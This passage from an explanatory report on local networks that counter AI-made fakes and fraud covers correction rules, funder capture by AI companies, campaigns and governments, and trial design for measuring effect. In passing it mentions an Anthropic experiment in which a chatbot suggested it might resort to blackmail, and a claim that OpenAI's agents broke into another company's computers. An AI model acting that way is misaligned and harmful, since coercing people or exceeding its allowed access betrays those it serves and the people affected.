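Before any fakes appear, a network should write down when it will issue a correction, and it should apply the same rule whichever candidate a fake attacks. For example, it might act when a clip has appeared in at least two local groups and a reviewer from each party agrees that the evidence shows it is false. The two reviewers could also ask whether they would make the same decision if the candidates' names were swapped.

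Written rules let people check the network's decisions, but they don't remove every bias. If most of the people who know the library's WhatsApp number are Democrats, the library will hear mainly about fakes that attack Democrats. The network should advertise the number at the gun club as well as the farmers' market, and ask both parties' local offices to send in suspected fakes. Also, if two reviewers must agree, one partisan can block a correction. A third person whom both parties accept, such as a retired judge, could settle disputes within an hour or two.

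### When one side deceives more

Critics of neutrality argue that it rewards dishonesty. If one campaign makes most of the fakes, a network that tries to look balanced will either let some of them pass or search for trivial faults on the other side. The result is false balance, like giving the minority of Czech doctors who are sceptical as much airtime as the majority.

This is a sound objection to equal numbers of corrections, but not to equal rules. Suppose Elena Ruiz's town sees twelve fakes during the campaign for mayor, nine attacking Ruiz and three attacking her opponent. A network that applied one rule to every clip would correct all twelve, while a network that aimed for equal numbers would correct three about each candidate and leave six fakes about Ruiz unanswered. The second network's counts would also be equal however the campaigns behaved, so residents could not use them to judge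 which side was deceiving them more.

Many of her opponent's supporters will then see nine corrections that help Ruiz and conclude that the library is working for her. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a biased network could produce the same count by ignoring fakes about their candidate. To let people tell the difference, the network can publish a list of every clip it received, with its reason for correcting or not correcting each one. Anyone who suspects that it ignored a fake can check the list and send in the clip if it's missing. A known supporter of Ruiz's opponent can also deliver some of the corrections, since he has nothing to gain from them.

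The network should be more careful about saying that one party deceives more than the other. Its own list depends on what residents happen to send in, and published totals can mislead too. For example, the 90% figure for Republican groups' share of AI adverts includes harmless uses of AI, so it doesn't measure deception. A messenger can explain how she knows that a particular recording of Ruiz is fake, but she seldom has the evidence to say which party lies more, and her neighbours don't need to know that to stop believing the recording.

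If some people still distrust the network after all this, it could invite them to review the next clip, or ask them which decision on the list they would change and why. If they find a real mistake, the network should correct it as publicly as it corrected the fakes. If they object only to the nine-to-three count, the network should keep its rule and accept that they may continue to distrust it.

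## Protecting the network from capture by companies, campaigns and governments

A network that people in both parties trust is valuable to anyone who wants to influence them. Capture occurs when a funder, company, campaign or government steers a messenger's content for its own ends. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that leading AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Election adverts are the most visible result, but industry groups, safety campaigners and the Pentagon have also recruited people who already had followings.

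### How a messenger loses her independence

The crudest way to capture messengers is to pay them per message. A creator who earns a fee for each post or click earns nothing if she looks at the evidence and decides to stay silent. A grant can have a similar effect even if the funder asks for nothing. If one foundation pays the coordinator's salary, the messengers will hesitate to contradict it, because a colleague could lose her job.

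Funders can also supply a script, which saves volunteers time but lets the funder choose the facts. They can also offer access, and a pastor who has toured a laboratory and dined with its founder may hold back criticism in order to be invited again. Other campaigners invent grassroots supporters online instead of recruiting messengers, which makes it harder for residents to recognise real supporters.

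A messenger who says only true things can still mislead people if her funder decides which true things she says.

### What a discovered payment costs

In the odds model, a messenger's claim is not evidence if a company pays her to make it whether or not it is true. If the claim had raised a listener's belief from 20% to 43%, his belief should return to 20% when he learns of the payment. He should also reconsider everything else she told him on the subject while the company was paying her, so one discovery can undo the effect of a year of talks.

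Secret payments to some messengers also make the honest ones less persuasive. Suppose residents hear that one in five of the network's messengers is secretly paid, but not which ones. If an honest messenger would make a claim 30% of the time when it is false and a paid one 90% of the time, residents should expect a messenger picked at random to make a false claim 42% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9). Both kinds would make a true claim 90% of the time, so residents should treat a messenger's claim as about 2.1 times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false (0.9/0.42). An honest messenger can then raise residents' belief in a claim from 20% to only about 35%.

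Disclosing a payment in advance spares people the shock of discovering it later, but it doesn't make the messenger's statements better evidence. They become better evidence only if she is free to say something else and still keep the money.

The payer may lose much less than the messenger does. The students questioned by Hovland and Weiss seemed to stop connecting an article with its source within four weeks, so some listeners may remember a paid claim after forgetting who paid for it. A campaign trying to win an election might find that worthwhile, but the messenger still has to live in the town afterward.

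### Influencers, supporter lists and false accounts

More than 80 influencers on X have probably received money to share articles about AI, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Model Republic is the news site of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. It found at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Most of the articles were favourable to the AI industry, and only three took a cautious view of AI. Some defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

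The influencers' use of the links is documented, but that they were paid for it is an inference. Their shortened links passed through a tracking address that carried a code for the creator and the campaign. Many links using that address led to pages tagged with the name of Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. In terms preserved in web code from December 2023, the firm promised creators fees for results such as clicks. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also invited her followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

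This makes payment likely, but it doesn't prove that the firm paid for any particular post. The clients are even harder to identify. One post, labelled as an advert, named Build American AI, an industry advocacy group. But an article praising Nvidia's sales doesn't show that Nvidia paid anyone to share it. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes an earlier case with weaker evidence, in which about a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill on chip exports in suspiciously similar posts within a few days. Model Republic suspected that technology companies might be paying them, but people who read the same talking points, or each other's posts, also end up sounding alike.

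Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts that asked people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. The group spent about a dollar for each of the more than 500,000 people on its list, whom it then described as grassroots advocates.

Most of them seem to be real people, but it isn't clear what they thought they were supporting. Some adverts said that Congress "must act now", while a template letter on the group's website asked legislators to remove unnecessary regulations. The group and its funder, Leading the Future, did not address Transformer's questions. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to campaign independently of candidates. Transformer also criticises Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, for presenting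 itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

The newsletter Obsolete, another critic of the industry, reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that pretended to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posed as someone afraid of AI and used violent language. If the connection is right, some of the extremism that readers blamed on people worried about AI came from their opponents.

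Johnston had earlier caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it no longer worked with that vendor. This reply concerned the invented journalists, not the two accounts.

OpenAI's role is disputed. Its president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main donors. Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer journalist, but OpenAI denied this. In June 2026 it said that Brockman and his wife had donated in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor knew about its operations.

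Election adverts show how far a funder will adapt its message to an audience. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. The super PAC Leading the Future gave $20 million to a group aimed at Democratic voters, which praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA". It gave another $20 million to a group aimed at Republicans, which called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior".

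Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, also funded separate groups for each party. In Texas, these groups ran adverts supporting a Republican and a Democrat, with different tones towards Trump. None of the adverts quoted or shown in these examples mentioned AI. Much of this money appears in public election filings, so Koltai did not have to infer it, but few viewers will look it up.

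These adverts show a risk for a network that pairs Republican and Democratic messengers. If the same company pays both, the second messenger's agreement adds no evidence to the first's.

### What the cryptocurrency industry did

The AI groups seem to be copying a method that worked for cryptocurrency. Coinbase, America's most popular cryptocurrency exchange, created a non-profit called Stand With Crypto. The non-profit gave candidates letter grades, set up local chapters of "crypto advocates" and visited the Capitol at least four times to argue for policies that Coinbase supported. Coinbase was also one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily on the 2024 election.

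According to Transformer, few of the advocates became effective organisers, but they still helped the industry. The industry could talk about the wishes of the "crypto voter" instead of those of a few executives, and politicians who dismissed the campaign risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. This effect is hard to separate from that of the election spending. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since people often credit the strategy to Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

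Coinbase built its own community group, but an AI company could use an existing one instead. It could suggest that the group supports it without scripting what members say, for example by publishing a photograph of church volunteers with its lobbyist. A network should therefore control the use of its name, pictures and membership list as carefully as it controls its talks.

### Creators paid to warn about AI

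Safety campaigners will probably approach a network that explains AI risk sooner than a chip company will, and the network's members may find the campaigners' money harder to refuse because they agree with the cause.

By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrollable AI, had funded 30 projects by content creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Its application form listed a budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid creators for individual videos. Together, the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder says the public knows too little about the danger and gets much of its information from creators.

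This funding is public, unlike the funding behind most of the posts that Model Republic traced. According to its own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires creators to disclose its support. But from September 2026 it gave priority to content about harmful incidents, loss of control and AI companies' race to replace people. A creator who investigated loss of control and decided that the fears were exaggerated would presumably have a poor chance of another grant. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, was less restrictive. Fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe.

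A funded campaign can mislead even if its creators are sincere. If a funder picks 30 worried creators from among thousands, hearing the same warning from all of them does not show that most creators agree. But a joint campaign is not necessarily a paid one. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, led by creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, delivers the signatures to lawmakers, but that is not evidence that anyone paid the creators.

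Hank Green, whose science channel carried a ControlAI sponsorship, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views and that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His public disagreement with the sponsor is good evidence that it has not bought his opinion, but doesn't show that the sponsored episode was balanced.

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder reported being offered funding for content about AI risk. 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a physics blog post, attributes the offer to philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI. The post defends such grants in general, saying that foundations and government departments have long paid for educational television and nobody minds because the programmes teach settled facts. But it argues that the offer suited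 Hossenfelder badly because her audience comes for her own judgment of what is true.

The distinction is useful, but it puts most explanations of AI risk on Hossenfelder's side. Unlike the alphabet, the claim that AI will escape human control is disputed among experts, so a funder who gives a grant to teach people about that danger has already taken a position. A grant to teach families to use a code word is much closer to *Sesame Street*.

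Creators who refuse grants still have a financial incentive, because they also earn from views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views.

Industry figures have attacked campaigning about AI risks. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The headline of *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) gives a figure of $1 billion for the alleged plot. Super PACs backed by technology companies and investors also accuse the campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included some of the campaigners' donors.

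Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates are trying to help the AI companies but sees "a real risk" that many are too cosy with them. The shared donors are documented, but the claim that people dislike AI because someone paid to persuade them is much weaker, since people can dislike it after losing work or receiving a call in a cloned voice.

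### The Pentagon's undisclosed influencers

A Washington Post investigation, quoted in *Paid influencers* (Cushing, 2026), reported that the Pentagon secretly gave government roles to several conservative veterans who promoted the defence secretary's views online and attacked people who scrutinised the administration. The three veterans in the quoted passages were retired colonels with between 135,000 and 620,000 followers each.

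For one of the men, the Post saw Pentagon records that listed an official email address and an assignment to a senior official's office. For the other two, the quoted evidence comes from people familiar with the matter. Cushing, who is openly hostile to the administration, acknowledges that nobody knows how much the men were paid, if anything, and says the Pentagon did not answer requests for comment. The case did not concern AI, but a government could use the same method to reassure people about its military AI or to frighten them about another country's.

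Working for a government is a problem when the audience doesn't know about it. Residents know who pays the county election clerk and can take it into account when she speaks. The colonels' followers couldn't, because they thought they were hearing from independent commentators.

### Anthropic and the clergy

Companies can use access to influence people who would never accept a fee. Anthropic has invited religious leaders, including Catholics, to advise it on how to make AI act ethically, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). When Pope Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah sat on the panel with the theologians. The article does not mention any payment.

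There is a good case for such contact. Priests who want to speak about AI need to hear from people who understand it, and a company deciding how its models should behave can learn from people who have long thought about ethics. The Rev. Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life argued that those who create a technology bear responsibility for it, adding, "So we need to talk to them." Despite this contact, the encyclical calls for legal limits on AI and criticises the concentration of computing power in private companies.

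Critics worried that Olah's presence would look like a papal endorsement. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who chairs Meta's Oversight Board, said he had "no doubt" that leading AI companies would love to co-opt religious communities. The encyclical also describes AI the way Anthropic does, as something that "grows" rather than something programmers code directly.

That wording shows little, because the description is reasonably accurate and a careful writer could have found it in many places. The encyclical's call for regulation is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Anthropic funds a campaign for AI safety rules. The criticism of concentrated private power is stronger evidence, since it applies to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. Overall, the document gives little sign of capture, but Anthropic could gain prestige from the event whatever the text said.

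Advocacy groups, like AI companies, seek religious allies. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. The religious groups may simply agree with the declaration, as they may agree with Anthropic on some points.

If an AI company invites Father Michael to visit, he could accept, pay his own fare, take a sceptical parishioner and tell the congregation afterwards what he heard. He should refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, even though this means he will learn less. Before he next preaches on AI, he could spend as much time with one of the company's critics. He should also decline to appear at a product launch, because his presence would help the company more than his parishioners.

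### Safeguards and their costs

American law won't do much to protect the network from capture. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) explain in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that Federal Trade Commission guidance says an influencer should disclose a payment from a toothpaste company, but doesn't cover political partnerships. Federal election disclaimer requirements usually don't apply to influencers' posts either. TikTok bans paid political content, but campaigns have hired creators to post there anyway.

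A network therefore needs its own disclosure rule, and should name its funders at the start of each talk as well as on its website. Some listeners will object to payments even when they are disclosed. In a July survey cited by Linzer and colleagues, 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even with disclosure, and only 18% said they should. The survey asked about candidates, so people may mind a grant for fraud prevention much less. Publishing accounts also helps messengers who take no money answer the accusation that someone is paying them.

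A cap on any one funder's share of the budget lets the network survive losing that funder. The network gives up any money above the cap, which in a poor town may mean fewer visits to people who need them. The cap has to count money by its original source, because money can arrive under another name. Leading the Future paid for adverts under two other names, and Linzer and colleagues describe a case in which Kremlin-linked money reached American influencers through a domestic firm.

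Funders should have no power to approve content. Serious funders may reject this condition, and the network may lose a useful check, since an AI company knows things about its own models that a librarian doesn't. As a compromise, the network could let any funder point out factual errors in writing, invite one of that funder's critics to do the same, and publish both sets of comments. The network would then decide what to change.

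Publishing contracts lets residents check these promises. But some donors will dislike the publicity, and someone who gives $50 has a fair claim to privacy, so the publication rule could apply only from $1,000 upwards. Messengers also need written permission to criticise a funder without losing their place in the network. They will then sometimes contradict each other in public, which is tolerable on AI policy but dangerous during a flood, so in an emergency they should still pass on the agreed warning.

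Finally, someone outside the network should check its accounts and listen to a random sample of its talks. An auditor costs money, and she may become friendly with the people she inspects or want to keep the work. The network could change auditors every three years and let critics of its funders help choose them. The support for all these safeguards comes from reasoning and the cases above, not from trials.

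### A sample grant offer

Imagine that the network in Elena Ruiz's town receives $80,000 a year: $20,000 from the county library, $18,000 from churches, $16,000 from a bank, $14,000 from a community foundation and $12,000 in small donations. No funder may provide more than 25% of its income. A charity that campaigns to slow AI development offers another $60,000 a year for two years, enough to hire a full-time coordinator.

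The charity would then provide 43% of the budget (60/140). With other income of $80,000, the network can accept at most $80,000 × 0.25/0.75, or about $26,700, from the charity. The network makes a counter-offer.

| Term | The charity's offer | The network's counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $60,000 a year | $26,000 a year |
| Payment | $48,000 fixed, plus $500 for each of 24 talks | All fixed, at the start of each year |
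| Subject | Loss of control of AI | Fraud, fakes and the main views of AI risk |
| Materials | The charity's slides, with its approval for changes | The network's own, with the charity's comments published |
| Contract | Confidential | On the network's website |
| Dissent | No public criticism of the charity | Messengers may criticise it freely |
| Audit | None | $3,000 a year for an outsider to check accounts and five random talks |

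After paying for the audit, the network would have $23,000 of the $60,000 left, which might pay for a coordinator two days a week. Before signing, its members should ask whether they would accept the same terms from an AI company that wanted people to hear about the benefits of AI. If they wouldn't, they are probably making an exception for a cause they like.

Even this contract might make the messengers less credible. Suppose a messenger tells a listener that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which is true but which he thinks is only 20% likely. Without the grant, she would raise his belief to 43%. Because of the grant, he now thinks she would repeat a false story of this kind 40% of the time instead of 30%. He still thinks she would repeat a true one 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.25, and she raises his belief only to 36%. With a gain of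 16 points instead of 23, the grant would have to help the network reach over 40% more people to make up the difference. If the suspicion also spread to the network's advice about fraud, the grant might not be worth taking.

Suppose the charity accepts, and a month later a parents' group offers another $20,000. The group's accounts show that all its money comes from the same charity. Together, the two grants would make up 37% of the network's budget (46/126), so the cap leaves room for less than $700 of the second one.

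## Measuring whether the network works

The library, churches and bank that fund the network in Elena Ruiz's town will want to know what their money achieves. The coordinator could report that messengers gave 60 talks last year and have 2,000 online followers, but these figures don't measure whether listeners learned anything new or remembered it.

### What to measure

The network can learn more by measuring six things in order.

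| Measure | How to check it for advice about cloned voices |
|---|---|
| Reach | Ask randomly chosen residents whether anyone has told them about cloned voices, and who |
| Understanding | Ask them to explain what to do if a relative rings for money |
| Belief | Ask whether a familiar voice proves who is calling |
| Behaviour | Make a mock call to people who agreed to one weeks earlier, and see whether they hang up and call back |
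| Persistence | Repeat the questions and the mock call after one month and six months |
| Trust in the messenger | Ask whether they would ring her about a suspicious message, and whether they would send money if a text in her name asked for it |

The order helps locate a problem. If most residents can explain how to call back but few do it during a mock call, the messengers should spend less time explaining and more time practising calls with them. The trust question has two parts because residents shouldn't trust every text that carries the pastor's name.

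Online counts are especially easy to misread. *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* reports that a Nigerian programme's adverts appeared on screens 58 million times. The programme ran 245 campaigns, which each reached 100,000 people on average. If nobody saw more than one campaign, they reached 24.5 million people in total. The researchers cautiously assumed complete overlap between campaigns, which gives a total of 1.9 million. Neither total measures how many people read an advert.

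Clicks are not a much better measure. *Experimental evidence on improving COVID-19 vaccine outreach among migrant communities*, a study of Facebook adverts in Germany, counted how many people clicked through to a booking site. It assumed that either 10% or 20% of the site's visitors got vaccinated, so one estimate is twice the other.

A programme might also change people's belief in false claims without changing their willingness to share them, or the reverse, so *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) scores the two separately. Researchers use many such scores, and *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) criticises the lack of a common framework connecting them. A network should therefore name its main measure before it collects any answers, or it will be tempted to report whichever measure improved.

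### Discernment

A programme can lower belief in fakes by teaching people to doubt everything. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends showing people both true and false items and scoring their discernment, which is average belief in the true items minus average belief in the false ones.

Suppose that before a talk, residents believe 60% of true items and 40% of fakes, so discernment, the difference between the two, is 20 points. Afterwards they believe 50% of true items and 20% of fakes, so discernment is 30 points. The talk seems to have worked, but residents also believe fewer true items. For this reason, Guay and colleagues advise checking belief in true items and belief in fakes separately.

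The residents judge more items correctly than before only if more than a third of the items they see are fake. If one item in ten is fake, they used to judge 60 items in 100 correctly (54 true and 6 fake) and now judge only 53 correctly (45 true and 8 fake). This comparison counts every mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for fraud, since believing one fake call can cost someone her savings. A network can give some mistakes more weight, as long as it chooses the weights in advance.

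Most people can tell true news from false fairly well before any training. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combined studies of 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news but were slightly too sceptical overall. Training can make people more sceptical. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* describes an experiment with a game that teaches players how people spread false news. Players got better at detecting fakes, but their general distrust rose by about as much, and their overall ability to tell true news from false did not significantly improve.

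The test itself may cause some of the added distrust. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that scepticism can rise when a study contains more false items than true ones. A network should therefore use equal numbers of true and false items in its tests.

Whether a lesson appears to work can also depend on the score used. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of their 749 American participants the persuasion techniques common in false claims, and reminded them that a persuasive claim may still be true. Everyone then rated 20 claims, including 13 false ones written by AI. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider on a seven-point scale among people who had the lesson than among those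 who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. But the probability of rating a true claim above a false one was 80% with the lesson and 76% without it, a difference that was just statistically significant. Somebody who chose the score afterwards could therefore call the same lesson a success or a failure. Guo and colleagues had registered the gap as their main measure, so they report no significant average improvement. Encouragingly, belief in true claims did not fall.

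Any improvement may also be brief. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again after a week, both the drop in false beliefs and the added scepticism had disappeared. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot corrected particular beliefs but did not teach people a lasting skill for recognising misinformation. A follow-up test should therefore include fakes that nobody has discussed with the residents.

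### Finding a fair comparison

Even a lasting improvement may have nothing to do with the network, so it needs to know what would have happened without the talks.

**Individual randomisation** is the simplest reliable method. If 200 people sign up for a talk, the coordinator can draw lots to decide who attends this month and who waits until spring. This prevents self-selection, in which careful people choose to attend and their caution is mistaken for an effect of the talk. However, neighbours share what they learn. If Grace attends and explains code words to Ruth, who is still waiting, the two groups' answers become more alike and the talk looks less useful than it was.

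**A cluster-randomised trial** reduces this spillover by assigning whole congregations or streets. It works best when the groups are far enough apart that their members seldom meet. However, it needs many more people than a trial that randomises individuals.

In a **phased rollout**, every church gets the programme, in an order drawn by lot. Churches may accept this more readily because none goes without. But the comparison ends when the last church joins, so the trial can't measure effects that take longer to appear or fade. And if the coordinator starts with the keenest churches instead of drawing lots, self-selection will again bias the comparison.

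A before-and-after survey is cheap but easy to misread. If a local fraud makes the news between the two surveys, residents may become more careful without any help from the network. People who found the talk useless may also not return the second form. Like the survey at the Harvard event, this design has no comparison group to reveal either problem.

In all these designs, people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. If Grace asks Ruth whether the talk helped, Ruth will probably say yes. Drawing lots doesn't solve this, because the people who attended know which answers the people running the network want. Somebody other than the messenger should ask the questions, as the Health Ambassadors trial's protocol on ISRCTN requires. Seeing whether people hang up on a mock call is also better evidence than their promise to do so.

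### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 70% of residents would call back before sending money, and the network hopes to raise this to 74%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each arm, meaning each of the two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

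- **z₁** is 1.96 at the 5% significance level, which accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.
- **z₂** is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.
- **p₁ and p₂** are the two shares, 0.70 and 0.74. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary, and come to 0.21 + 0.1924 = 0.4024.
- **(p₁ − p₂)²** is the difference squared, or 0.0016.

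The study would need about 1,970 people per arm (7.85 × 0.4024 / 0.0016). Detecting a rise of 2 points would take about four times as many, because the formula squares the difference.

Members of one congregation tend to resemble each other, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 strangers. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. The sample has to grow by the design effect:

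design effect = 1 + (people per cluster − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 50 people per congregation and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, to about 3,900 people per arm from 78 congregations. Interviewing only 20 people in each congregation would cut the sample to about 2,700 per arm but require 137 congregations. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials, notes that adding clusters (here, congregations) usually helps more than adding people to existing ones, though it costs more. With only ten congregations per arm, even unlimited interviews would provide no more information than interviewing 500 unrelated people (10/0.02).

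Poor attendance increases the sample a trial needs. If only half the people invited come, a 4-point effect on those who attend shrinks to 2 points across everyone invited, and the trial needs four times as many people. The network can't drop the absentees from the count, because that would bring back self-selection.

### What a small group can do

Few towns can recruit 3,900 people per arm. With 100 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so a real rise of 4 points could look like a fall of 8.

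A small group can instead test an outcome that should change a lot. If 40% of people can carry out a call-back correctly before training and the network expects 70% to do so after it, the formula gives a sample size of only about 40 people per arm. That result would show that the training teaches the skill, but not that people will use it under pressure.

A network can also pool its results with those of other networks that use the same questions. Athey and colleagues pooled 819 experiments with vaccine adverts. The average experiment had 1,861 responses and could reliably detect only a change of about 6 points, but the average effect was 0.55 points. Individually, 99 experiments showed a statistically significant benefit or harm at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 82. If a town ran one such experiment and got a striking result, it would probably be due to chance. The pooled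 results were precise enough to show the small average effect.

About 380 randomly chosen residents are enough to estimate a percentage for the whole town to within 5 points, and 218 members are enough for a club of 500. Naqvi and colleagues also note that studies of fairly similar people typically use 9 to 20 interviews. Ten people who describe the mock call may explain why they stayed on the line, though interviews can't measure an effect.

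### Cost per person changed

To find out what each change costs, the network should divide the extra cost by the extra result:

(cost with the programme − cost without it) / (result with the programme − result without it)

*Evaluating the impact of interventions to improve full immunisation rates in Haryana* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) calculates the cost per extra immunised child in 130 Indian villages where people who were good at spreading news passed on word of vaccination sessions. Vaccination in those villages cost $101,427, about $11,900 more than it would have cost at the rate in the comparison villages (about $89,500). The news-spreaders brought in an estimated 2,404 extra fully immunised children over 14 months, at a cost of about $4.95 each.

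Dividing the total cost by the number of fully immunised children gives $12.90 per child, but that count includes children whose parents would have brought them anyway. The $4.95 figure doesn't show what a new network would cost, because it excludes the nurses, managers and record system that both sets of villages already had. Finding the news-spreaders and sending them messages cost only about $1,550, and most of the rest went on the extra vaccines. The estimate also depends on the measured effect on immunisation, which looked less certain in the researchers' later analysis.

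Figures for advertising need similar care. Athey and colleagues' $3.41 is the cost of changing one person's survey answer. They also give $5.68 per vaccination, but they had no vaccination records for the people in the experiments, so they assumed that a change in answers would raise vaccination as much as the difference between American counties suggested. Larsen and colleagues used real vaccination counts to estimate that the Trump adverts cost about a dollar per vaccination, but this estimate was very uncertain.

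Suppose local talks for 600 people cost $9,000, including a fair value for volunteers' time. That is $15 per listener. If a trial shows that the talks raised the share of listeners who call back by 4 percentage points, they changed the behavior of 24 people, at $375 each. Many of the 24 will never get a fraudulent call, so preventing one loss costs more than $375.

### Scoring understanding of AI risk

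A talk on AI risk should make people's understanding more accurate, whether or not it makes them more worried. While experts disagree so widely, nobody can say how worried a listener should be. A network that counted greater alarm as success would also reward its messengers for exaggerating. If the evidence is as frightening as some people think, listeners who understand it should become more worried without the network aiming for that.

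No standard test of this kind seems to exist, but a network can adapt the discernment score. The test needs true statements, some worrying and some reassuring, along with false statements that exaggerate the danger and others that understate it. "Most AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry" exaggerates it, since 3% named extinction in the 2024 survey. "Nearly all experts think people could always switch off a misbehaving AI" understates it, since 35% thought so in Field's survey. Subtracting belief in the reassuring falsehoods from belief in the alarming ones shows whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

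| Invented results | True statements believed | Alarming falsehoods believed | Reassuring falsehoods believed | Discernment | Lean towards alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any talk | 50% | 40% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| After a frightening talk | 70% | 65% | 15% | 30 | 50 |
| After a balanced talk | 70% | 25% | 25% | 45 | 0 |

The frightening talk raises discernment but also replaces one set of listener errors with another, so a network that measured only discernment would miss the harm.

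The network should also ask people to explain in a few sentences why some experts expect a catastrophe and others don't. Two graders, one from each side of the debate, can score the answers without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer had heard the talk. The network can ask how worried people are and publish the results, as long as nobody treats raising or lowering worry as the goal.

### When to stop

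Before the network starts, it should write down what would be reason to stop, because once problems appear, the coordinator's salary may depend on continuing. The outside auditor could decide whether to stop.

A messenger who asks a resident for money or a bank code should stop work that day while somebody investigates. Talks should also stop immediately if a funder has secretly changed their content, if messengers are receiving threats, or if the network keeps repeating a claim it knows to be false.

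Other warning signs appear only in surveys. Residents may start to disbelieve genuine flood warnings, or lose more true beliefs than false ones. Trust may collapse among one party's supporters, or people may leave AI talks believing more alarming falsehoods than before. Such results can occur by chance. If a network runs twelve separate monthly surveys, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. The network could pause an activity after the first bad result, repeat the survey with new people, and end the activity if the result holds.

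It may be right to close the network if it doesn't help people, even if it does them no harm. A trial with 100 people is too small to show whether it helps, but a large trial might, as the Facebook trials did for the doctors' videos. If the network closes, it should keep its fraud number working for several months, with a message telling callers to ring their bank, because some people will still have the number written down at home.
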